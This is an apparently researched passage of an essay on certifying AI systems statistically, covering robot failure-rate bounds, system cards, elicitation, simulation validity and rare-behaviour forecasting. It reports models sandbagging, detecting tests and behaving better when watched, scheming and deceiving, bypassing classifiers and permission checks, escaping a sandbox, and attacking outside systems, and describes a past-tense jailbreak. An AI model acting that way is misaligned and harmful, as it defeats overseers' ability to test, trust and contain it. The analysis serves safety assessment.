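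Bayesian methods normally require an assessor to state a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can do convincingly. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less, and then assumes the worst case consistent with what the assessor has stated. For example, the assessor may be willing to say only that there is a 90% chance that the robot meets its engineering goal, a failure rate g of at most one per million hours. The certificate requires a rate of at most p, one per 100,000 hours. In the worst case, a robot that meets the goal only just meets it, and a robot that misses the goal has a rate just above p, where failures are as hard to notice as possible. After n clean hours, the odds that the robot satisfies the certificate are then at least

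(prior odds of meeting the goal) × e^((p − g)n).

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the system meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes enough failure-free hours to multiply the starting odds by about 2.1. That is 83,000 hours, compared with 300,000 under the zero-failure rule. The requirement rises to 327,000 hours if the assessor starts with 50% confidence, and to 571,000 at 10%.

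Most of the reduction in trials therefore comes from the prior belief, and an authority has to decide whether to accept that belief. A verified safety filter might justify a strong prior belief, but a developer's general confidence in its engineers would not. Strigini acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

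### Making rare failures easier to find

Developers can also use importance sampling to make failures more common in simulation. The simulator produces dangerous situations more often than they occur in real life, and each one gets less weight to correct for the difference. Suppose someone runs across the robot's path in 1 of 10,000 real encounters. If the simulator includes a runner in half of its encounters, each failure involving a runner counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The cross-entropy method searches automatically for the situations most worth oversampling.

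Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. Suppose one encounter in 100 brings a person within 4 metres of the moving robot, one in 100 of those brings them within 2 metres, and one in 100 of those ends in an unsafe pass. The overall rate of unsafe passes is then one in a million, but a few thousand simulated runs at each stage would be enough to estimate it.

Both techniques need far fewer simulated runs, but they estimate the failure rate only in the simulation. The weights are wrong if people run more often than the developer believes, and oversampling cannot reveal a cause of failure that the simulator leaves out. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) adds that such methods typically report either a single estimate or a confidence interval that becomes accurate only as the sample grows. A certificate needs an interval that is valid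 for the number of runs the tester made.

Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, combines sampling with symbolic analysis, which uses a program's code to work out what it does for a whole range of inputs at once. They illustrate it with a small monitoring program that always gives the right answer for inputs below 50 but may fail for larger ones. In use, only 0.57% of inputs are 50 or more. A solver proves that the program is correct for inputs below 50 but cannot determine whether it is correct for the others. DiSE therefore samples only from the others, which makes each test 176 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs. On programs whose failures are rare and concentrated in this way, DiSE needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

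The tool handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs whose frequencies are known, so it suits the ordinary code around a neural network better than the network. The arithmetic behind it applies more widely. If a proof covers 99% of the robot's encounters, the failure rate in the other 1% can be 100 times higher for the same overall rate, so testers need only about a hundredth as many trials. Someone still has to show that the unproved encounters make up no more than 1% of the total.

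### Levy and Perl's certificate

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's scheme, an authority sets the range of disturbances the system must withstand and the tolerated failure rate, which may be as strict as aviation's. The second stage uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. For a network that detects pedestrians, for example, RoMA starts with one image.

1. It makes many randomly disturbed copies of the image, within the agreed range.
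2. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest score given to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them and checks again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would exceed a set threshold.

gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of pedestrian images and averages the results. To get the upper bound, it then adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one.

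The fitted curve lets RoMA report a very low failure rate without observing any failures. On networks small enough for an exact count, its estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

At one failure in a billion, however, the answer depends on the shape of the curve about six standard deviations from its centre, where a sample of 1,000 copies has no scores. Suppose one copy in 10,000 fails for a reason unrelated to the other scores, perhaps because a reflection hides the pedestrian's legs. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of including no such case. The scores could then pass the normality check even though the true failure rate was 100,000 times the limit. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to software reliability models, which engineers can check at moderate failure rates but not at the very low rates for which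 they want to use the models.

Levy and Perl accept that the method depends on normally distributed scores. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences given to a language model, the scores often failed the normality check even after rescaling. The estimates were still close. In one case the estimate was 94.44% and the exact figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small if the tolerated failure rate is a few per cent, but it is 1.7 million times a tolerated rate of one in a billion. When the check fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances, for example by testing word substitutions instead of typing errors. The certificate would then not cover typing errors, even though users will still make them.

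The error margin is an even bigger obstacle. Getting it down to a size of d with confidence C takes

n = ln(1/(1 − C)) / (2d²)

sampled images. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The zero-failure rule would require 4.6 billion trials, which is 500 million times fewer. Levy and Perl present their braking example as a proof of concept and report no measurements from it. With a margin of one percentage point, the same formula requires about 23,000 images, so the scheme looks practical for much looser limits.

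Its scope is also narrower than "the brakes work". gRoMA starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so a pedestrian the network misses in perfect visibility doesn't affect the score. The disturbances are random, and Levy and Perl exclude malicious ones. Randomness is a reasonable assumption for dirt on a lens, but chatbot users choose their inputs, and some look for ones that cause harm.

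### Certifying a finished policy

Two methods from 2026 apply statistical testing to policies trained by reinforcement learning, with limits loose enough to check by testing. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for a buyer who cannot look inside a vendor's policy, such as a telephone company buying software to control its antennas. The buyer runs the policy in a simulator for 10,000 independent episodes, first without noise and then with various levels of noise in its sensors and actions.

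An episode counts as a failure if the agent doesn't complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget. Counting both prevents an agent from looking safe just because its runs end early. The Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact formula, then converts the number of failures into an upper limit on the failure rate. The policy passes if this limit is at most 5%. The confidence level is 90% that the limits for all the noise settings in a set hold at once.

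GS and colleagues tested 12 policies, one for each combination of four training algorithms and three tasks. Without noise, only two passed, both trained with a Lagrangian method. One controlled a four-legged robot that failed in 0.81% of episodes, with an upper limit of 1.04% on its failure rate. The other controlled a very simple robot called Point, which failed in 2.87% of episodes, with an upper limit of 3.28%. A simulated car trained in the same way failed in 4.60% of episodes and was rejected because its upper limit was 5.10%. Another car would have passed on safety alone, but it failed to complete its task in 10% of episodes.

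The Point robot still passed with noise at a level of 0.1 in its actions, but it failed in 68% of episodes when its sensor readings had the same level of noise as well. This matters to a buyer who plans to install the robot where its sensor readings may be noisy, such as in poor lighting.

The safety budget was 100 per episode, four times the limit used to train the Lagrangian policies, so an episode could count as safe despite many violations. The four-legged robot never exceeded this budget in 10,000 noise-free episodes, which supports an upper limit of about one in 2,500 on the share of such episodes that would exceed it. The warehouse robot's certificate allows roughly one unsafe event in 12,500 shifts, and every violation counts as an unsafe event.

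In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) try to reach a decision with far fewer runs of each new policy. They apply their method to industrial plants, where a conventional controller can take over if the evidence is unclear.

1. A search program simulates the policy under different levels of sensor noise, delay and drift. It concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, especially where the plant is likely to operate, and uses about 152 runs.
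2. A neural network trained on 200 other policies uses the results to predict the new policy's risk.
3. The developers compare the network's predictions with the measured safety of a further 500 policies and calculate a margin to allow for underestimates.
4. The procedure approves the policy if the predicted risk plus the margin is at most 5%, and rejects it if the prediction alone is above 5%. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the conventional controller in charge.

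The theorem guarantees at most a 10% chance that the procedure approves a policy that fails in more than 5% of scenarios. As in Haroon and Fleming's guarantee for training data, the 10% is out of all policies, including those the procedure rejects. If 8% of a developer's policies were unsafe, a procedure could approve all of the developer's policies and still meet the limit.

In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. The unsafe share rose when the plant's conditions differed from those in the specification, to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch and 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Regular recalibration reduced the latter to 9.2%.

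The theorem also requires the new policy to come from the same source as the 500 used for calibration. Those all came from similar training runs with different settings and random starting points, so it would not cover a policy from another vendor. Jang and colleagues present the method as an extra check for industrial control and say it should not replace certification in fields such as aviation and medicine.

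### What every bound assumes

All these calculations assume that the trials represent real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester will measure an accuracy of 94% on a sample that is 90% cats, and 86% on a sample that is 90% dogs. At the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. Testers can correct for this by reweighting their results, but only if they know how often each situation occurs in use, which they have to forecast for a new product.

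The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 10,000 chatbot tests are 100 questions, each worded in 100 ways, and the chatbot responds the same way to every wording of a question. The testers then effectively have 100 trials, which are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%, or 30,000 harmful answers a day instead of 300. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption with a statistical model that gives a system a separate probability of failing again immediately after a failure. An assessor can use this model to allow for correlation, but needs some evidence of how strong the correlation is.

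Testers also have to recognise failures. If a checking program notices only half of a chatbot's harmful answers, 10,000 apparently clean tests are consistent with as many as about 600 harmful answers a day. More tests with the same checker will not reveal what it misses, so developers have to measure its accuracy separately on answers that people have judged carefully. Recognising failures is rarely a problem with a simulated robot, because the simulator records every distance and speed.

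Finally, the calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Strigini considers this assumption normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because if the evidence cannot support a claim even under ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too strong. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. So if developers retrain the robot after a failure, they have to restart the count of trials without failure, unless other evidence links the two versions.

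Restarting a test after a failure can mislead an authority if the developer reports only the last attempt. A robot that fails in one shift in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 clean shifts. If its developer makes a trivial change after each failure and resets the count, the robot has a better than even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts. The authority therefore needs the record of every attempt, including the ones the developer abandoned.

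## Behavioural tests of language models and agents

Developers run thousands of tests on a language model before releasing it, but few resemble the trials that the zero-failure formula assumes, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything people will ask the model to do. Developers instead choose situations in which something might go wrong and observe what the model does. They publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, faults and safeguards.

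### What developers test before release

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers. A program can mark many of these tests automatically, but some measure how much the model helps people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of one such exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Of 16 participants who worked on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

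Tests of tendencies measure what a model does when it has a choice. Testers may give it an impossible task to see whether it cheats, or plant a honeypot, which is an opportunity to misbehave apparently unobserved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a honeypot placed among difficult hacking problems, and a test of whether the model deceives users when its search tool is broken. Anthropic's main test of this type is an automated audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios.

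In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make the system do something forbidden. They may look for a jailbreak, an input that gets round the model's refusals, or use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read.

Developers also test the safeguards around the model. Most of these are classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous exchanges. Testers measure how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones the classifier blocks.

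### One system card, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one set of weights released in two forms. Fable, for the general public, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic tested Mythos to learn what the underlying model could do, and Fable to learn what the public would encounter.

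1. **Chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic ran exercises with people as well as automated tests. It concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards from the previous Fable model.
2. **AI research.** Anthropic measured how much the model sped up its own research and also used outside testers. It rated the risk as low because the model remained well below its human researchers.
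3. **Hacking.** The model had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any that Anthropic had released. The company set its classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.
4. **Harmful requests.** Mythos gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as its predecessor.
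5. **Agents.** The model refused malicious computer tasks about as often as recent models. In a simulated influence campaign, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test was too easy to separate strong models and the targets were simulated people.
6. **Alignment.** In the automated audit, the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was less honest under pressure than recent models. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, where it had previously said "very low".

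None of these conclusions is an upper bound on a failure rate. The closest to one comes from Anthropic's internal monitoring of the model, which its staff were already using. The monitoring caught the model working around classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At a million responses a day, that rate would allow up to 100 such cases a day, not counting any that the monitoring missed.

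Anthropic says it changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because it was more uncertain after the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The test scores did not prompt this change either. An assessor should give the company credit for lowering its confidence, but a change of this size shows how much the earlier rating depended on things the tests had not covered.

Anthropic's thresholds describe abilities in words, and its staff judge whether a model's scores show that it has one of them. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the card for the next model, calls these decisions "a function of vibes" and asks what biology score would have triggered the higher threshold, though he agrees with Anthropic's decision on biology. A regulator could reasonably accept expert judgement here, as aviation authorities do for software, but without a written pass mark it could not check whether a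 model had passed.

### Why tests can show that an ability is present but not that it is absent

A model that breaks into a test server has shown that it can do so, but a failure may be due to poor instructions or the wrong tools. Testers use prompts, tools or further training to get a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached that best performance, so an evaluation can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

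CyberSecEval 2 tests whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first succeeded in only 5% of the cases involving one common type of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that provides a model with tools and organises its work. The model then succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt, and in all of them when allowed several attempts. Its weights had not changed, so an authority that had relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated what it could do.

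Barnett and Thiergart consider misuse by people easier to assess than harm by a model acting on its own, because an attacker can use only the abilities that people know how to draw out. If testers are better at drawing out abilities than any likely attacker and still cannot cause harm with the model, it is reasonable to assume that attackers can't either. Barnett and Thiergart think this approach could work in principle, but that current evaluations very probably overlook important routes to harm or draw out too little of what models can do.

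The argument fails for a model that acts on its own, because the model may use abilities that no tester found. It might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test. Testers can try to prevent this by training the model on examples of the dangerous task, but they have no examples of tasks that people can't do. Honeypots, which are tests that give a model a chance to misbehave, can reveal a bad tendency, but a model that passes may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

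Companies also test for precursors, easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and rely on the gap to give them time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has shown that abilities arrive in a fixed order. If a better training method improves the precursor and the dangerous ability together, the warning comes too late.

### How far strong elicitation and safety margins can help

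The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that a certificate could rest on a narrower claim than a permanent upper bound on everything a model could ever do. One such claim is that nobody with basic technical training will be able to use this model to develop a new biological weapon in the next six months. To support it, developers can give their testers advantages that outsiders lack, including a version of the model without safety training, the ability to train it further, and expert help. If those testers fail, people with fewer resources will probably fail too.

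A safety margin then accounts for better elicitation after the test. Suppose an authority regards a model as dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of attack tasks, and the best testers get it to complete 10%. If new tools have rarely more than doubled such scores within six months, the model should stay near 20% or below for that long, and even a fourfold improvement would leave it at 40%, below the threshold.

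A margin of four or five times would not have covered the jump from 5% to 71% in Barnett and Thiergart's example, a factor of 14. The original testers had elicited very little, and stronger elicitation at the start would have left less room for improvement. But a developer who proposes such a margin has to justify it from the record of past jumps, which includes examples like this one.

Anthropic's practice already partly resembles this reply. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while the company improves its classifiers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned behaviour into separate claims with different levels of confidence, including that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The report's listed limitations include that this claim could be wrong and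 that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

A claim that expires is useful only if the developer can act when it does. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it. If the weights are public or stolen, the company can't take them back, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers are then in almost the same position as the evaluators. The reply is therefore strongest when the concern is misuse of a model that stays on its developer's computers. For a model that might act on its own, the reply also requires evidence that the model performed as well as it could in the tests.

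### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The model may write something like "this looks like a test", or the only signs may be in its internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts that in 2024 Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested during an information retrieval task, and that a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, could often identify the precise purpose of an alignment test.

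In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, was to come from a test. Given one transcript of each type, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human raters reached 92%.

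Models' awareness of being tested soon affected what companies could report. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from tests that tempted models to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The model had often written that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic suspected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so, and did not trust its behaviour to show how it would act in a real situation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Anthropic also found significant awareness of testing in Mythos 5, which did not always mention it.

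The company now also looks inside the model for signs that it believes it is being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect this belief to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

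| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A model that notices a test could still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, as Anthropic tells its models to do, so these figures do not mean that 43% of the results are wrong. The essay mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without that estimate, an assessor knows that the audit is less reliable than it looks but not how far to correct its results.

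In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's reasoning models covertly broke rules less often when they reasoned that they were being tested than when they reasoned that they weren't. Test results for those models therefore looked better than their behaviour in real use would have been.

Measurements of whether models know they are being tested depend on how the measuring is done. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell transcripts of current tests from transcripts of real use. The choice of model that had written the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the measurements, enough to change which models ranked as most aware. A question that revealed one model's awareness very well could do little better than chance with another. A low reported rate of awareness may therefore only mean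 that the question was the wrong one for that model, which is the same problem Barnett and Thiergart describe.

Tests provide weaker statistical evidence about a model that can detect them. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't detect a test, and it detects 90% of tests regardless of their subject. Of 10,000 tests without a failure, only about 1,000 then provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the model detects every test, the limit is 100%. Most models probably don't behave this way, but an assessor would need separate evidence to rule it out, because the test results would look the same.

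*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, concluded that reliable safety testing before deployment has become harder. It found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. According to the review's announcement, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can also change their behaviour depending on whether they are being tested.

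### Adversarial inputs and small changes of wording

Unlike a random sample of users, an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets a particular dangerous answer out of a chatbot. The chatbot has a 37% chance of passing all of 10,000 random tests. But a program that tries one random wording a second has a 95% chance of finding one that works in a little over eight hours, or 30,000 attempts.

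A clever attacker needs far fewer attempts, because they can learn from each refusal what to try next. Once an input works, the attacker can reuse and publish it, and the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%. The failure rate under attack therefore depends on how hard people try, so testers cannot estimate it from a sample as if it were a fixed property of the chatbot. This is less of a problem for the warehouse robot, because staff seldom search for a position where its sensors will miss them.

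Small changes of wording can get a model to comply with harmful requests it usually refuses. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion put such requests into the past tense, so that "how do people make" a firebomb became "how did people make" one. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, complied with 1% of the direct requests, but with 88% when the researchers could try 20 past-tense versions of each. They also showed that developers can defend against this trick by adding past-tense examples to the training data, but nobody has a complete list of the other weaknesses that would need fixing.

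Current models also respond differently to the same type of request in different settings. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the company's website, safety instructions placed before the conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about tracking people and influence operations. It also gave harmless answers to slightly fewer single harmful requests. A refusal rate therefore applies only to the questions, format and instructions used in the test.

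Red-teamers test a system by imitating attackers. Their work can support a claim such as that ten specialists spent 500 hours on a system without finding a general jailbreak. This is useful evidence about attackers who have similar skill and spend a similar amount of time, but no formula converts it into a failure rate, and thousands of amateurs may together spend far more time than the specialists did.

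### Time, cost and access

Better elicitation and longer red-teaming both need time with the model, and outside testers don't get much. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers reported having days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers often shared a single connection with other testing groups and quickly reached its limit on requests.

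Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, the independent evaluator METR assessed whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's own AI research (METR, 2026). METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks to test the model's abilities. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An assessor could use such a report as evidence about whether the model would accelerate AI research, but it is not a general approval of the model.

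Hard tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, based on serious unpublished weaknesses. Information about one such weakness can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and governments also bid for it. Easier tests are cheap, but leading models score so highly on them that the results no longer distinguish between the models.

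Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says much of this is because companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". More time and better access would considerably strengthen the evidence from red-teaming and capability tests. They would help less with evaluation awareness, because a model that can detect a test may still detect it when testers have more time.

### Tests that affected outside systems

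In July 2026, OpenAI models acting as agents during a safety test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. These happened during controlled hacking evaluations and caused no known harm, according to Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 also saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

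Anyone who certifies a system by testing it before release assumes that the tests are safe. This is reasonable for a robot behind a fence, but a capable agent with a network connection can cause harm during a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model would cause harm during training or internal evaluations. He and others want outside testing to begin during training.

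Containment also conflicts with realism. If testers cut an agent off from the internet, they can't see what it would do there, and the agent may infer from the missing connection that it is in a test. If they leave the connection open, the agent can attack real systems. Testers can build an imitation of the internet, but it must be realistic enough that the agent believes it is real and secure enough that the agent can't escape. Chan thinks it would be very hard to prevent escape by a system much more intelligent than the people who build the imitation.

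### Faults that tests have caught

Testing has nevertheless found serious faults in models before their public release. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic against using it, even internally. Anthropic's own testers found that early versions obeyed harmful instructions too readily. The company traced this partly to a training dataset it had accidentally left out, and largely corrected the problem before release. No proof or safety filter would have revealed the missing data, because nobody had formally specified the behaviour the model was supposed to learn from it.

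The Hugging Face incident led to a new test, in which OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its release because the model triggered safety protocols.

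A fall from 48% to zero is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size, and it is good evidence that the newer model behaves better in situations of this type. But 100 independent trials without a failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%, and almost no authority would accept an agent that attacked the wrong computer that often.

A good score can also mean that the model has learned to pass the test. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training on it. Developers can partly guard against this by testing models in situations that differ from those they trained them for. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best audit scores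 of any model to date but acknowledges that the tests still have limits. To check a repair, an outside assessor needs scenarios that the developer has never seen, and ten business days is little time to write them.

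## Studies of whether tests predict behaviour in use

A test result supports a certificate only if it predicts what the system will do in use. Researchers can measure this property, called predictive validity, by comparing the behaviour a test predicts with the same system's behaviour in use.

A test may predict behaviour well enough for one purpose but not for another. If a simulator ranks ten robot policies correctly, a developer can use it to choose the best one. A certifying authority needs to know the policy's failure rate, which the simulator can get wrong for all ten policies even if it ranks them correctly.

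### Robots in simulation and in reality

Several recent studies run the same robot policy in a real workspace and in a simulated copy, and count how often the robot completes its task in each. Task success is close to what reward measures in training. *SimFoundry* (2026) includes results for three general-purpose policies on two tasks, restated here as failure rates.

| Task | Policy | Real failures | Simulated failures |
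|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking dishes | π0 | 0% | 66% |
| Stacking dishes | π0.5 | 0% | 36% |
| Stacking dishes | GR00T N1.6 | 60% | 100% |
| Putting away a marker | π0 | 52% | 96% |
| Putting away a marker | π0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| Putting away a marker | GR00T N1.6 | 68% | 100% |

The simulator never ranked a worse policy above a better one, and the correlation between real and simulated success was 0.88 for the dishes and 0.92 for the marker, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Yet the simulated and real failure rates differed by 32 to 66 percentage points. Correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, so it can be high even when the simulated rates are far from the real ones.

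Other simulators match real results more closely. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports nearly equal simulated and real success rates across three tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality, even though the starting positions were drawn from the same range of situations as the simulator's training data. An assessor therefore can't assume that simulation gives a cautious estimate.

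A simulator that underestimates task success may also underestimate danger. If a simulated gripper drops objects too often, the simulated arm may never reach the point in the task where the real arm would hit somebody. These studies count failed tasks rather than injuries or collisions, so they provide little evidence about whether this happens.

These studies also cover only common failures. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used 16 to 27 attempts for each saved version of a policy. Even if a policy never failed in 27 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 10%. The simulator reproduced how performance changed during training. In one case, both real and simulated success rates peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000. This helps a developer decide which version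 to keep, but it does not show that the simulator could predict an event that happens once in 100,000 hours.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that a simulator should above all preserve the ranking of policies and the pattern of what makes them fail. This makes sense for development, where the decision is which policy to improve or choose, but the absolute failure rate matters more for certification.

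Developers can correct an imperfect simulator with some real trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI agents for physical machines, describes a method called SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a few real ones that each have a simulated counterpart. The pairs show how far the simulator is off, and the result is a confidence interval for real performance. In the textbook version of this correction, with unlimited simulated trials, n real trials become worth about

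n / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of the same trial. If ρ is 0.9, 100 real trials are worth about 526. If it is 0.3, they are worth only 110. In SureSim's own low-correlation experiment, the simulated trials did not improve precision at all.

The simulator therefore has to predict which individual trials will fail, which is harder than ranking policies. If the warehouse robot has one unsafe event in 12,500 shifts, a few hundred paired trials will probably include no real failure, and the developers will have no way to tell whether the simulator predicts failures. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, most results for agents that write code to control robots come from simulation alone.

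### Forecasting rare answers from small tests

A test of a language model may use a thousand prompts, but the deployed model receives billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts, because it chooses its words partly at random. The method measures this chance for each question, even when the test produces no failures.

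1. For each test question, they estimate the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer.
2. They take the ten questions with the highest probabilities.
3. They fit the formula ln(1/pₙ) = c × n⁻ᵏ, where one question in n has a probability of at least pₙ, and c and k are constants.
4. They extend the formula to the number of questions expected in use.

Suppose the most dangerous question in 100 has a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. If p is the chance of a harmful answer, ln(1/p) has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in questions, the most dangerous question in 10,000 will get a harmful answer about 3% of the time, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 18% of the time. The statistical theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect this pattern, but the researchers also had to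 check it against data.

In one study, researchers generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest probability that any single question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would produce a harmful output. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Some errors were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. Larger samples improved the forecasts, and with 900 test questions and 90,000 in use, 86% were within a factor of ten.

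Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of questions would have more than a set chance of producing a key piece of harmful information. Those forecasts were off by an average factor of six or seven. In a separate experiment, they varied the instructions given to a model and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose that option, and were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small test had made the bad option more likely than the good one.

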